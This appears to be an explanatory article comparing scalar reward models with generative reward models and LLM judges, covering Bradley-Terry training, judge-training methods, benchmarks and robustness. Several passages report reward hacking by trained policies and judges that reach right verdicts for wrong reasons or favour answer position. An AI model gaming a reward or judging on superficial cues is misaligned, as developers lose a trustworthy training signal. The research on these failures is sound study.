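# Generative reward models and LLM judges compared with scalar preference classifiers: how robust each is, and how each is fooled

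## What are scalar reward models, generative reward models and LLM judges?

A reward model rates the answers of a language model. Developers use reward models to train language models, to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, and to filter training data. Nearly all reward models are themselves language models, and there are two main designs. A *scalar reward model*, also known as a scalar preference classifier, returns one number per answer. A *generative reward model* returns its judgment as text, which can be a single letter naming the better of two answers or several paragraphs of analysis with a verdict at the end. Generative reward models belong to a wider class called *LLM judges*, which includes any large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to evaluate answers. A language model trained with a faulty reward model learns its faults too, so it matters how each design fails.

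### Why training needs an automatic scorer

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the *policy*) writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. A short program can check the answer to a sum, but no such program exists for "write a tactful letter to my landlord", and people cannot read answers as fast as a policy writes them. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Every sampled answer therefore needs a numerical reward, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *RRC* (2026).

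In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), there are too few people to judge every answer the policy writes. People judge a limited set of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgments and then scores whatever the policy writes. The human judgments are mostly *preference pairs*. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which a labeler sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer are then recorded together. Labelers disagree quite often, so *RewardBench* puts the ceiling on accuracy for some older preference test sets at only 60 to 70%.

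### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to get from pairs to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which statisticians first used to rank players and teams from match results. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

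Here sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. For example, *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt to name two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is a full sentence that lists sharks, whales and dolphins. If a scalar reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.2, the difference is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% of people would prefer A.

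During training the model's rewards start out more or less arbitrary, and the following loss pulls them towards the human choices:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the labeler chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs by widening the gap where the model agreed with the labeler and closing or reversing it where the model disagreed. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the response the labeler rejected, which is 0.27 if the labeler chose A and 0.73 if the labeler chose B, so training changes the model most on pairs where it was confident and wrong.

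The loss contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73% and the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. Because both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, this constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and a reward of 4 on one prompt need not mean a better answer than a reward of 3 on another. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that the size of the gap hardly matters either for picking good answers, since any scorer that puts answers in the right order will do. When the reward is used in an algorithm like GRPO, the size of the gap affects how far each update moves the policy, so Wang and colleagues want larger gaps to go with larger differences in quality.

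Sun and colleagues also point out a limit of the sporting analogy. In the data they cite from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' replies, each chatbot had taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. An answer in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, and the reward model must then score answers that appear in none. Its scores for new answers depend entirely on which features of the training text it learned to detect, and these can be the wrong ones.

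*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with real rewards. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" incorrectly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the incorrect sentence. Read as Bradley-Terry scores, these rewards give the correct sentence about a 50% chance of being preferred to the short incorrect one, and the long incorrect sentence about a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one.

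### Where the number comes from

A language model converts its input into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and its last layer converts that vector into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To build a scalar reward model, a developer takes a trained language model and replaces this last layer with a linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden vector's entries. That sum is the reward. The rest of the model keeps the same structure.

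A scalar reward model takes the prompt and one answer as input. Although it is trained on pairs, it scores each answer separately, so swapping A and B flips the sign of the score difference but doesn't change which answer scores higher. It also can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because three numbers can always be put in order.

### The same pair put to a judge

An LLM judge keeps its text output layer. Its prompt contains the question about ocean animals, both answers and an instruction to say which is better. In the simplest version the judge produces a single verdict token, "A" or "B". The probabilities of these two tokens express a preference, and a judge that puts 0.73 on "A" agrees exactly with the scalar model above. The corresponding training loss is the ordinary one for predicting text, with the human choice as the correct next token:

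loss = −log P(correct letter | prompt, answer A, answer B)

Mahan and colleagues describe this as strictly more general than Bradley-Terry, because it does not assume that each answer has its own score. But without that assumption, a judge can choose a different answer when the order of the two is swapped. Its preferences can also be cyclic, favoring A over B, B over C, and C over A, and Wang and colleagues had to add a step to repair such cycles.

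A *reasoning judge* writes an analysis before its verdict. Mahan and colleagues show what two such judges wrote about the ocean animals. The first, a Llama 3.1 8B model that they prompted but did not train, assessed the answers under headings such as helpfulness and relevance and credited B with a more comprehensive list. The same model after training on preference data (described in the next section) found A short on detail, but chose it because the question had asked for two species and B named three. A reader can check that argument against the question, unlike the bare scores 1.2 and 0.2. The analysis varies between samples, and sometimes the verdict does too. Mahan and colleagues therefore used majority voting, sampling 32 verdicts from the same judge on each pair and taking the most common one.

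### Kinds of judging

*Pointwise* judging scores one answer alone, while *pairwise* judging chooses between two answers shown together. Scalar reward models work pointwise. LLM judges can do either, and the choice affects their results enough that *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested each generative model both on rating single answers and on picking the best of four. It reported the better result for each model, which slightly favors the judges.

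Judging is *reference-based* if the prompt includes a known correct answer, such as the published solution to a mathematics problem. The judge then mainly has to compare each candidate answer with the reference. In *reference-free* judging, the judge must work out what is correct without one. The popular Arena-Hard prompt instructs the judge to write its own reference answer before evaluating the candidates. This still counts as reference-free because nobody has checked that answer.

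### Three senses of "robust"

People who call a scorer robust may have any of three properties in mind, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

*Accuracy under distribution shift* means that the scorer still picks the better answer when the prompts or answers differ from its training data. The shift may come from time alone. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a judge stays accurate on answers from models newer than those that produced its training answers. Measuring accuracy under shift requires new pairs of answers with trustworthy labels.

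*Stability under harmless changes* means that the verdict stays the same when the input changes but the merit of the answers does not. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) covers 26 LLM judges of computer code, all of which were sensitive to changes such as answer order, variable names and misleading comments. Asking the identical question twice doesn't test this stability, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict both times. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but clearly favoured one position in the prompt.

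*Resistance to optimisation* is how reliable a scorer remains when it judges answers from a policy that is being trained on its scores. The policy drifts towards whatever earns a high reward, including answers that nobody would have thought to put in a test set. *Reward hacking* is a rise in reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies after RLHF. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same data and found that the generative one was much better at ranking answers, but most of its lead disappeared when each model provided the reward in training. Neither result proves reward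 hacking, since a policy can turn out badly for other reasons. For example, Malik and colleagues found that results can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different families of base model.

### The benchmarks

Most of the accuracy figures in this field come from four public test sets. RewardBench pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. Its four sections cover ordinary chat, hard chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). RewardBench 2 has harder material in six domains, and about 70% of its prompts are real user requests that no earlier test had used. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench.

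RM-Bench pairs correct answers with answers that contain subtle errors, and gives each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers the comparisons where both answers have the same style, and "easy" accuracy covers those where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. "Hard" accuracy covers those where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so it comes close to a test of stability.

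JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), contains difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one incorrect, so judges can't use differences in style between models to identify the correct one. Each judge evaluates every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error.

| Benchmark | Size | What counts as correct | Score from guessing |
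|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Chosen answer scores higher | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, most with four answers | The one correct answer scores highest of four | 25% |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Correct answer scores higher | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs written by GPT-4o | Correct answer wins across both orders | 25% for a judge that tosses a coin each time; 50% for a scalar model with random scores |

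The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A scorer does well there if it places every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring any correct answer over another. JudgeBench has a further 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes in its count.

All four benchmarks are still in use, and *RM-OPD* (2026), which proposes a way to train generative reward models, reports results on each. But the best general-purpose models now score close to the maximum on the two-answer sets. When Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges in March and April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the label on 96.4% of JudgeBench and 95.6% of RewardBench, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6% and 94.3%. GPT-4o reached 66.7% on JudgeBench, where Tan and colleagues had found it only slightly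 better than guessing in 2024. Norman and colleagues' figures leave out ties and use one judgment per pair, which is more lenient than JudgeBench's own rule. That may partly explain why Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* entry, which covers 19 judges and uses both answer orders, still marks the benchmark as not saturated.

Scalar models remain competitive with generative ones despite their simpler design. In a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2, 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench. The paper's own generative system, which uses a model with 27 billion parameters, scores 85.0%, 91.5% and 82.1%. An older generative reward model with 32 billion parameters scores 56.1% on JudgeBench, 26 points below the paper's system, whereas the best generative and scalar models differ by only 2.1 points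 on that benchmark.

Scores under the same benchmark name do not always measure the same thing. For example, *RM-OPD* splits each four-answer item of RewardBench 2 into three separate comparisons. If each comparison counts on its own, a scorer that ranks the correct answer second of four earns two-thirds of the credit, but the official rule would give it none.

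## How are generative reward models trained to give a verdict?

A generative reward model starts as an ordinary language model, which can already judge answers to some degree. Mahan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before any training as a judge, on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. When the model named the better answer immediately, it agreed with the label on 52.25% of pairs, hardly better than guessing. When it reasoned first and they took the majority of 32 verdicts, it reached 67.75%. A scalar reward model built from the same Llama model and trained on UltraFeedback reached about 73 to 74%, so a judge needs training to catch up.

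### Training on the verdict alone

The simplest objective is the loss from the previous section, −log P(correct letter | prompt, answer A, answer B). Training on this loss alone brought the Llama judge up to the scalar model's level on UltraFeedback. But the model learns from only one token per pair and is never trained to write an analysis. In use, it works much like a classifier whose outputs are letters.

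### Training on reasoning and verdict

To train a reasoning judge by imitation, the developer needs a written justification (a *rationale*) for each pair. The loss then has two terms:

loss = −log P(rationale | prompt, A, B) − log P(correct letter | prompt, A, B, rationale)

The first term sums over every token of the rationale, which may have hundreds, while the second covers a single token, the verdict letter. That letter is already nearly certain once the rationale includes the conclusion that A is more suitable. Most of the training signal therefore teaches the model to reproduce the rationale's wording, whether or not that wording helps to find the better answer.

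Preference datasets usually record which answer won but seldom explain why. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) used about 40,500 examples that had rationales to train a second model, which writes a rationale when given a pair and its label. They applied this model to a million pairs that had only labels. For each pair they sampled several rationales and favoured one that was probable given the pair and label but improbable without them, which penalises stock phrases that would fit any pair. They then ran three more rounds, each on half a million unlabelled pairs, in which the reward model supplied the label and the second model wrote the rationale.

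A model that knows the label can argue for it without examining the answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, 2025) put the label into the prompt for some training examples and found that the model sometimes took shortcuts in the resulting critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

### Keeping the model's own successful reasoning

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 method, needs neither a second model nor written rationales. The model attempts each problem, the developer keeps the attempts that reached the correct answer, and the model trains on those with the ordinary text loss. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. Mahan and colleagues applied this to judging, with the preference label as the correct answer.

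Take the pair of answers about ocean animals from the previous section, for which the correct verdict is A, and suppose that the judge samples four rationales:

| Sample | Reason given | Verdict | STaR | DPO (next step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B has the more comprehensive list | B | Dropped | Rejected, against sample 2 |
| 2 | The question asked for two species and B names three | A | Kept | Preferred, against sample 1 |
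| 3 | A comes first and looks tidier | A | Kept | Preferred, against sample 4 |
| 4 | B is a full sentence | B | Dropped | Rejected, against sample 3 |

STaR keeps sample 3 despite its poor reason, because it filters samples only by verdict. It does not train on samples 1 and 4. If all four samples had chosen B, the pair would have dropped out of training, so the hardest pairs contribute least to training. For such pairs, the original method reveals the correct answer and asks the model to justify it, which brings back the risk that the model will argue for whatever verdict it is given.

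On UltraFeedback, the trained judge scored 67.4%, about the same as before training, probably because the model was training on rationales it could already write. Mahan and colleagues also tried rationales from GPT-4, a stronger model. Training only on these lowered accuracy to 62.6%. When they used GPT-4's rationales for the first round and the judge's own samples afterwards, accuracy rose to 71.7%. Good rationales from another model seem to help only if the judge then trains on its own.

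### Setting good reasoning against bad

Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes use of the discarded samples as well. It is a way to train a language model on pairs of its own outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Here each output is a rationale with its verdict, and the preferred one is the one that reached the correct verdict. Write w for the preferred output and l for the rejected one:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log [P(w) / P_ref(w)] − β log [P(l) / P_ref(l)])

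All four probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the two answers. P comes from the judge in training, and P_ref comes from a frozen copy made at the start of training. The constant β sets how strongly a change from that copy affects the loss. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with β log [P / P_ref] in place of the reward.

Before training, P equals P_ref, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of sample 2 and halves that of sample 1. With β at 0.1, the bracket becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. The judge becomes more likely to check how many species the question asked for and less likely to reward a longer list. But in the second pair, it becomes more likely to prefer the tidier answer.

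With this objective, Mahan and colleagues' judge reached 73.9% accuracy on UltraFeedback, which matched the scalar model and was 6.5 points higher than with STaR's filter alone. On UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems, the same method raised the judge's accuracy from 68.8% to 90.2%, though the scalar models they trained on that data reached about 94%. The wrong rationales were therefore very useful for training. These figures are all for data similar to the training data. The methods ranked differently on other kinds of data.

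### Rewarding the correct verdict

In DPO, the developer collects a batch of rationales before training on it, so the judge's outputs gradually become less like the samples it is learning from. Reinforcement learning draws fresh samples from the judge at every step. The judge is trained as the policy is in RLHF, except that a rule compares each judgment with the preference label and returns a reward. With GRPO and a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the four samples above earn 0, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the update makes samples 2 and 3 more likely and samples 1 and 4 less likely. If all four had the same verdict, each reward would equal the average and the judge would learn nothing from the pair in that step.

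Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used almost exactly this reward in *J1*. Some versions of their judge received it only if they were right in both answer orders. They trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers, with no human preferences. For 17,000 pairs, a language model produced the worse answer by distorting a real user request and answering the distorted version. The other 5,000 each contained a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. They also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10. Its training needs no labelled scores, because the judge is rewarded for both scores in a pair if the better answer gets the higher one.

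An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same 22,000 pairs with two rounds of DPO, so it allows an unusually close comparison with J1. On JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter J1 scored 42.0% against EvalPlanner's 30.2%, and the 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 60.0% against 56.6%. On RewardBench, the larger J1 scored half a point below EvalPlanner. Reinforcement learning therefore helped the small judge much more than the large one.

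DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that Liu and colleagues built from the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, can score any number of answers at once. It first writes *principles*, which are criteria for the request at hand, then a critique of each answer, and then a score from 1 to 10 for each. The idea came from a small experiment on RewardBench's hard chat questions. Before this training, Gemma scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles that GPT-4o had written and that had led to correct scores. Because the GPT-4o principles were selected using the labels, the experiment shows that good criteria help a judge but not that a judge can find them unaided. The training was meant to teach the model to write good criteria itself.

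It had two stages. The first resembled STaR with one more filter: besides dropping samples with wrong scores, the developers dropped every pair on which all samples were right, because it was too easy. The second stage was GRPO with this reward:

- +1 if the best answer received a strictly higher score than every other answer
- +1 if there was only one answer and its score equalled the labelled score
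- −1 otherwise

Many recipes add a reward for following the required format. Liu and colleagues instead used a larger KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the judge's output drifts from the starting model's. They found that this kept the format intact and avoided severe biases.

### What the starting model contributes

The generative model in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has a more finely graded reward. The dataset contains about 40,000 pairs, with ratings from three to five people each. The judge predicts a helpfulness score for each of the two answers and a ranking score, which says which answer is better and by how much. The reward subtracts all its errors:

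reward = −100 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|

For example, a judge that predicts helpfulness scores of 4 and 2 when the annotators gave 3 and 3, and whose ranking is two steps off, gets a reward of −(1 + 1 + 2) = −4. For full reward, the judge has to predict the margin correctly as well as the winner.

The first attempt, from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, did not succeed. The second started from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, a smaller model which its developers had derived from the same Llama model and then trained further on reasoning tasks, and it worked. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also includes a scalar model trained on the same full dataset from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

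| Design | Starting model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5% | 53.4% |
| Generative | Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1 | 82.7% | 75.1% |
| Scalar | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 68.9% |

The two generative models differ most when judging requires working something out. On JudgeBench's coding questions, the Llama version scores 45.2% and the other model 76.2%, while on RM-Bench's safety questions the Llama version is slightly ahead, at 91.4% to 90.6%. The training seems to mostly teach a judge to apply reasoning skills it already has.

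In the first and last rows of the table, which compare the two designs with the same data and starting model, the scalar design won by 6 points on RM-Bench and by over 15 on JudgeBench. Part of the JudgeBench gap may be due to its rule on contradictory verdicts, which can lower a pairwise judge's score but never a scalar model's. Even so, when a paper reports that its generative model beats its scalar one, a difference in starting models may explain some of the gap. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the best generative model leads the best scalar model by 75.1% to 73.7% on JudgeBench, but only the generative one started from a model with reasoning training. Generative training on the full dataset also took 3,264 node-hours, compared with 30 for scalar training, where each node has eight H100 processors.

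*HelpSteer3-Preference* concludes that generative reward modelling requires a starting model that thinks before it responds. J1 is a counterexample, since Whitehouse and colleagues also started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and their training raised its JudgeBench score from 48.6% to 60.0%. Each of their training pairs included a deliberately worse answer and their reward was all-or-nothing, whereas the HelpSteer3 judge had to match fine gradations in human ratings. Either difference could explain why one attempt worked and the other didn't. But 60.0% is well short of the 75.1% that the reasoning model reached, so the weaker claim that the starting model's reasoning ability has a large effect on the result still holds.

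### Writing a critique and then computing a number

A judge that writes a grade out of 10 has only a few grades to choose from, so ties are common, and the grade gives no probability that one answer is better than another. A scalar head gives fine-grained scores and a probability, but an ordinary scalar model scores the answer without reasoning first. In hybrid designs, the model writes a critique, and a linear layer then computes the reward from the prompt, the answer and the critique.

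At first the critiques came from outside. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques from models such as GPT-4 Turbo to the preference data on which it trained scalar models. Critique-out-Loud, which Ankner and colleagues published in the same year, moved the writing into the reward model itself. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, describe it as joint training on two tasks: imitating critiques by a stronger model, and predicting preferences. In outline the loss is a sum:

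loss = −log P(critique | prompt, answer) − log sigmoid(r(chosen, its critique) − r(rejected, its critique))

After training, the reward model writes its own critique, which the scalar head takes as input, so the stronger model is no longer needed. *MM-RLHF* (2025) uses the same kind of sum for multimodal models, with training critiques based on human annotations.

Lee and colleagues raise two objections to this recipe. First, the scalar head may be trained on critiques that somebody else wrote, but in use it is given the model's own, which can be worse or simply different. *MM-RLHF* has this mismatch, since its scalar head trains on the annotated critiques. Second, the first of the two loss terms rewards a critique for resembling the example, and neither term rewards it for helping the scalar head rank the answers.

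Their own design, LatentRM, removes the example critiques. One model, the generator, reads all the answers and writes criteria, an evaluation of each answer and a score for each. A second model, which starts as a copy of the generator with a scalar head, reads the whole text and computes its own reward for each answer from the hidden vector just before the written score. Training maximises

average over sampled critiques of log P(human ranking | prompt, answers, critique)

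where the probability comes from the scalar rewards by the Bradley-Terry formula, or by its extension to longer rankings, the Plackett-Luce model. Ideally one would maximise the log of the average probability. The average of the logs can never exceed that (Jensen's inequality), so pushing it up raises a floor under the real target, and it is much easier to compute.

Each training step updates both models. The scalar model learns to give the human ranking a higher probability after reading the critique. The generator learns by reinforcement, and its reward for a critique is the log of that probability. Suppose the generator samples two critiques of the ocean-animal pair. The scalar model gives "A is better" a probability of 0.73 after the critique that counts the species and 0.27 after the one that praises the fuller list. The rewards are log 0.73 = −0.31 and log 0.27 = −1.31. Their average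 is −0.81, so training makes the first critique more likely and the second less likely. A third critique that raised the probability to 0.9 would get a reward of −0.11. A reward for the correct verdict would be the same for the first and third critiques, but LatentRM gives the third a higher reward because it is more convincing.

Lee and colleagues also considered drawing the critiques from a model that knows the label, which is the standard way to train such a system. They decided against it because of the compute it would require and because such a model might invent a justification for any label. The benefit of the end-to-end objective looks small so far. On held-out data similar to the training data, LatentRM's rank correlation with the reference rankings was 0.712, compared with 0.706 for a hybrid with separate objectives and 0.673 for a plain scalar model.

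### Correct verdicts with bad reasons

In sample 3 in the table above, the judge chose answer A because it came first and looked tidier. STaR kept that rationale, DPO treated it as the preferred response, and reinforcement learning gave it the same reward as sample 2. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, argue that this failure is common and gets worse with training. They call it "deceptive alignment", which here means only that a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The term usually refers to a model hiding its goals from its developers.

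One of their examples is a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. A human expert preferred response B, partly because response A omitted the product name and exceeded the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B, but o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons and o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini cited B's emoji and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without counting the characters in either response.

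To measure this at scale, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses GPT-5 to break each human explanation into a checklist of points. The judge lists its own reasons, and another language model matches the two lists one to one, so that a single vague reason can't count as several points. *Rationale consistency* is the share of human points that match one of the judge's reasons. The best of 19 recent models reached only about 40%. Scores from a weak matcher and a strong one agreed almost perfectly, so the choice of matcher makes little difference.

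The paper then turns the checklist into a training reward:

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × average precision of the reasons

Average precision is calculated by finding, at each reason in the judge's list that matches a human point, the share of reasons so far that have matched. These shares are added up and divided by the number of human points. If there are four human points and the judge gives three reasons, of which the first and third match, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the result is 1.67 / 4, or 0.42. If the first and second had matched instead, the shares would be 1/1 and 2/2, and the result would be 2 / 4, or 0.5, so the judge scores higher by putting its strongest reasons first. Because the two factors are multiplied, good reasons with the wrong verdict get no reward. This was necessary because, when the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the judge listed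 good reasons and then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

In the main comparison they trained two models twice with the same procedure, once with this reward and once with a reward for the verdict alone:

| Model | Benchmark | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
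| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |

The gains on JudgeBench are 9.1 points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger, or 7.7 on average, although the paper's text puts both above 7. Since only the reward differs, the comparison is good evidence that the checklists improved the judges. It doesn't show that a better objective would do the same without new data, because the checklists contain human information that a label alone lacks.

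The verdict-only reward also made the reasoning worse than it had been before training. Rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, while the combined reward raised it to 37.2%. On a separate set of creative-writing examples, it fell from 23.9% to 16.8% with the verdict-only reward and rose slightly, to 25.3%, with the combined one. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the reasons, and the share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training. The two kinds of training earned nearly the same reward for verdicts throughout, so a developer who tracked only verdict accuracy on the training data would not have noticed the decline in reasoning.

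A checklist measures agreement with the reasons that annotators wrote down, so a judge gets no credit for spotting a real error they missed. A match also doesn't prove that the listed reasons produced the verdict, as the contradictory judge in the reasons-only experiment shows.

Other researchers have applied the same idea with different measures. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) scores a critique by its F1 against human critiques, and *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a similar F1 to compare critiques from judges trained by imitation, DPO, GRPO and several rationale-based rewards. F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of reasons in the judge's and the human's lists. If a judge gives three reasons, a human gives four, and two match, F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. The order of the reasons doesn't affect the score, but adding reasons that match none of the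 human's lowers it.

All of these measures depend on human-written explanations, which cost more to collect than labels. Language models could write the explanations instead, but *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* advises against relying on this for now, because even the strongest models recovered few of the reasons people gave.

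## Do generative reward models stay accurate on data unlike their training data?

Some do, but their accuracy on unfamiliar data depends at least as much on how they are trained as on the fact that they write text. When a scalar model and a reasoning judge start from the same language model, the reasoning judge is usually more accurate on unfamiliar mathematics. On chat, code and safety, the two are much closer, and the scalar model is sometimes more accurate. Some kinds of generative training make a judge less accurate on new data than it was before training.

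A reward model can be accurate on held-out pairs (pairs from the training dataset that the developer keeps back for testing) without having learned what the developer intended. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the GENIES benchmark, built 69 distribution shifts and found that reward models did not learn by default to judge whether an answer followed the instruction. They instead favoured personas that resemble internet text. This finding is about reward models in general, so it doesn't show whether scalar or generative models stay more accurate on unfamiliar data. Comparing them would require training one of each from the same starting model on the same data, then testing both on held-out pairs and on pairs from another source.

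### One starting model, two training datasets

Mahan and colleagues ran this comparison in 2024, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained a Bradley-Terry scalar model, a generative model that names the better answer immediately, and the reasoning judge from the previous section, which learns by DPO from its own good and bad rationales. They also trained PairRM, a classifier that reads both answers together. In one experiment they trained on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs on general instructions, and in the other on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. They used RewardBench as the unfamiliar data in both.

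After training on UltraFeedback, all four models scored about the same on held-out pairs, but their scores differed on RewardBench. The reasoning judge scored 81.9%, the generative model that wrote no analysis scored 78.9%, and the two classifiers scored lower. Most of the reasoning judge's lead over the other generative model came from the safety section, where it scored 91.0% and PairRM, the next best of the trained models, scored 81.8%. On the chat, hard chat and reasoning sections, the two generative models scored about the same.

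UltraInteract produced a much larger split. The scalar model was about four points ahead of the reasoning judge on held-out pairs, but on RewardBench's reasoning section the order was reversed:

| Model after UltraInteract training | RewardBench, reasoning section |
|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | 87.2% |
| The same Llama model, prompted but untrained | 76.6% |
| Generative model without reasoning | 70.8% |
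| Bradley-Terry scalar model | Below 50% |

On the other three sections, which have little in common with UltraInteract, the untrained judge scored highest, at 78.0%. The reasoning judge scored only three points lower, while the models that write no reasoning did poorly.

The scalar model scored below the roughly 50% expected from a model that had learned nothing useful, so it must have learned a preference that pointed the wrong way on the new data. The way RewardBench was built may explain this. For the mathematics part, Lambert and colleagues paired reference solutions with wrong answers written by an OpenAI model, so right and wrong answers differ in style as well as in correctness. A scalar model that had learned to score the style of model-written solutions higher would repeatedly pick the wrong answer. Mahan and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the scalar model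 still failed, but much of the failure's size comes from how the benchmark was built. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are better tests in this respect, because the same model writes the right and wrong answers.

### How much of the lead came from reasoning?

All the generative scores above are majority votes over 32 sampled verdicts. With one verdict per pair, the reasoning judge trained on UltraFeedback drops from 81.9% to 78.5% on RewardBench, slightly below the 78.9% of the generative model that writes no analysis. Voting makes little difference to the model without analysis, because the majority of its 32 sampled letters is nearly always the letter with the higher probability. The reasoning judge's lead therefore came from combining many analyses, since a single analysis gained nothing on average over naming a letter immediately. Voting helped even more after UltraInteract training, raising the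 reasoning judge's overall RewardBench score from 74.4% to 79.2%.

A text output layer also doesn't prevent a model from learning narrow habits. After training on the reasoning problems in UltraInteract, the generative model without reasoning scored 70.8% on reasoning problems, almost six points below the Llama model's score before any training.

Nor is it enough for a judge to write out its reasoning. Mahan and colleagues trained three kinds of reasoning judge, all of which wrote an analysis before the verdict and all of which had the benefit of 32 votes. These are their scores after three rounds of training:

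| Training method | UltraFeedback, held-out | RewardBench afterwards | UltraInteract, held-out | RewardBench afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rationales with the correct verdict (STaR) | 67.4% | 77.1% | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| Set good rationales against bad ones (DPO) | 73.6% | 82.6% | 90.2% | 79.2% |
| Imitate rationales by a model that knew the label | 73.2% | 69.5% | 90.8% | 58.2% |

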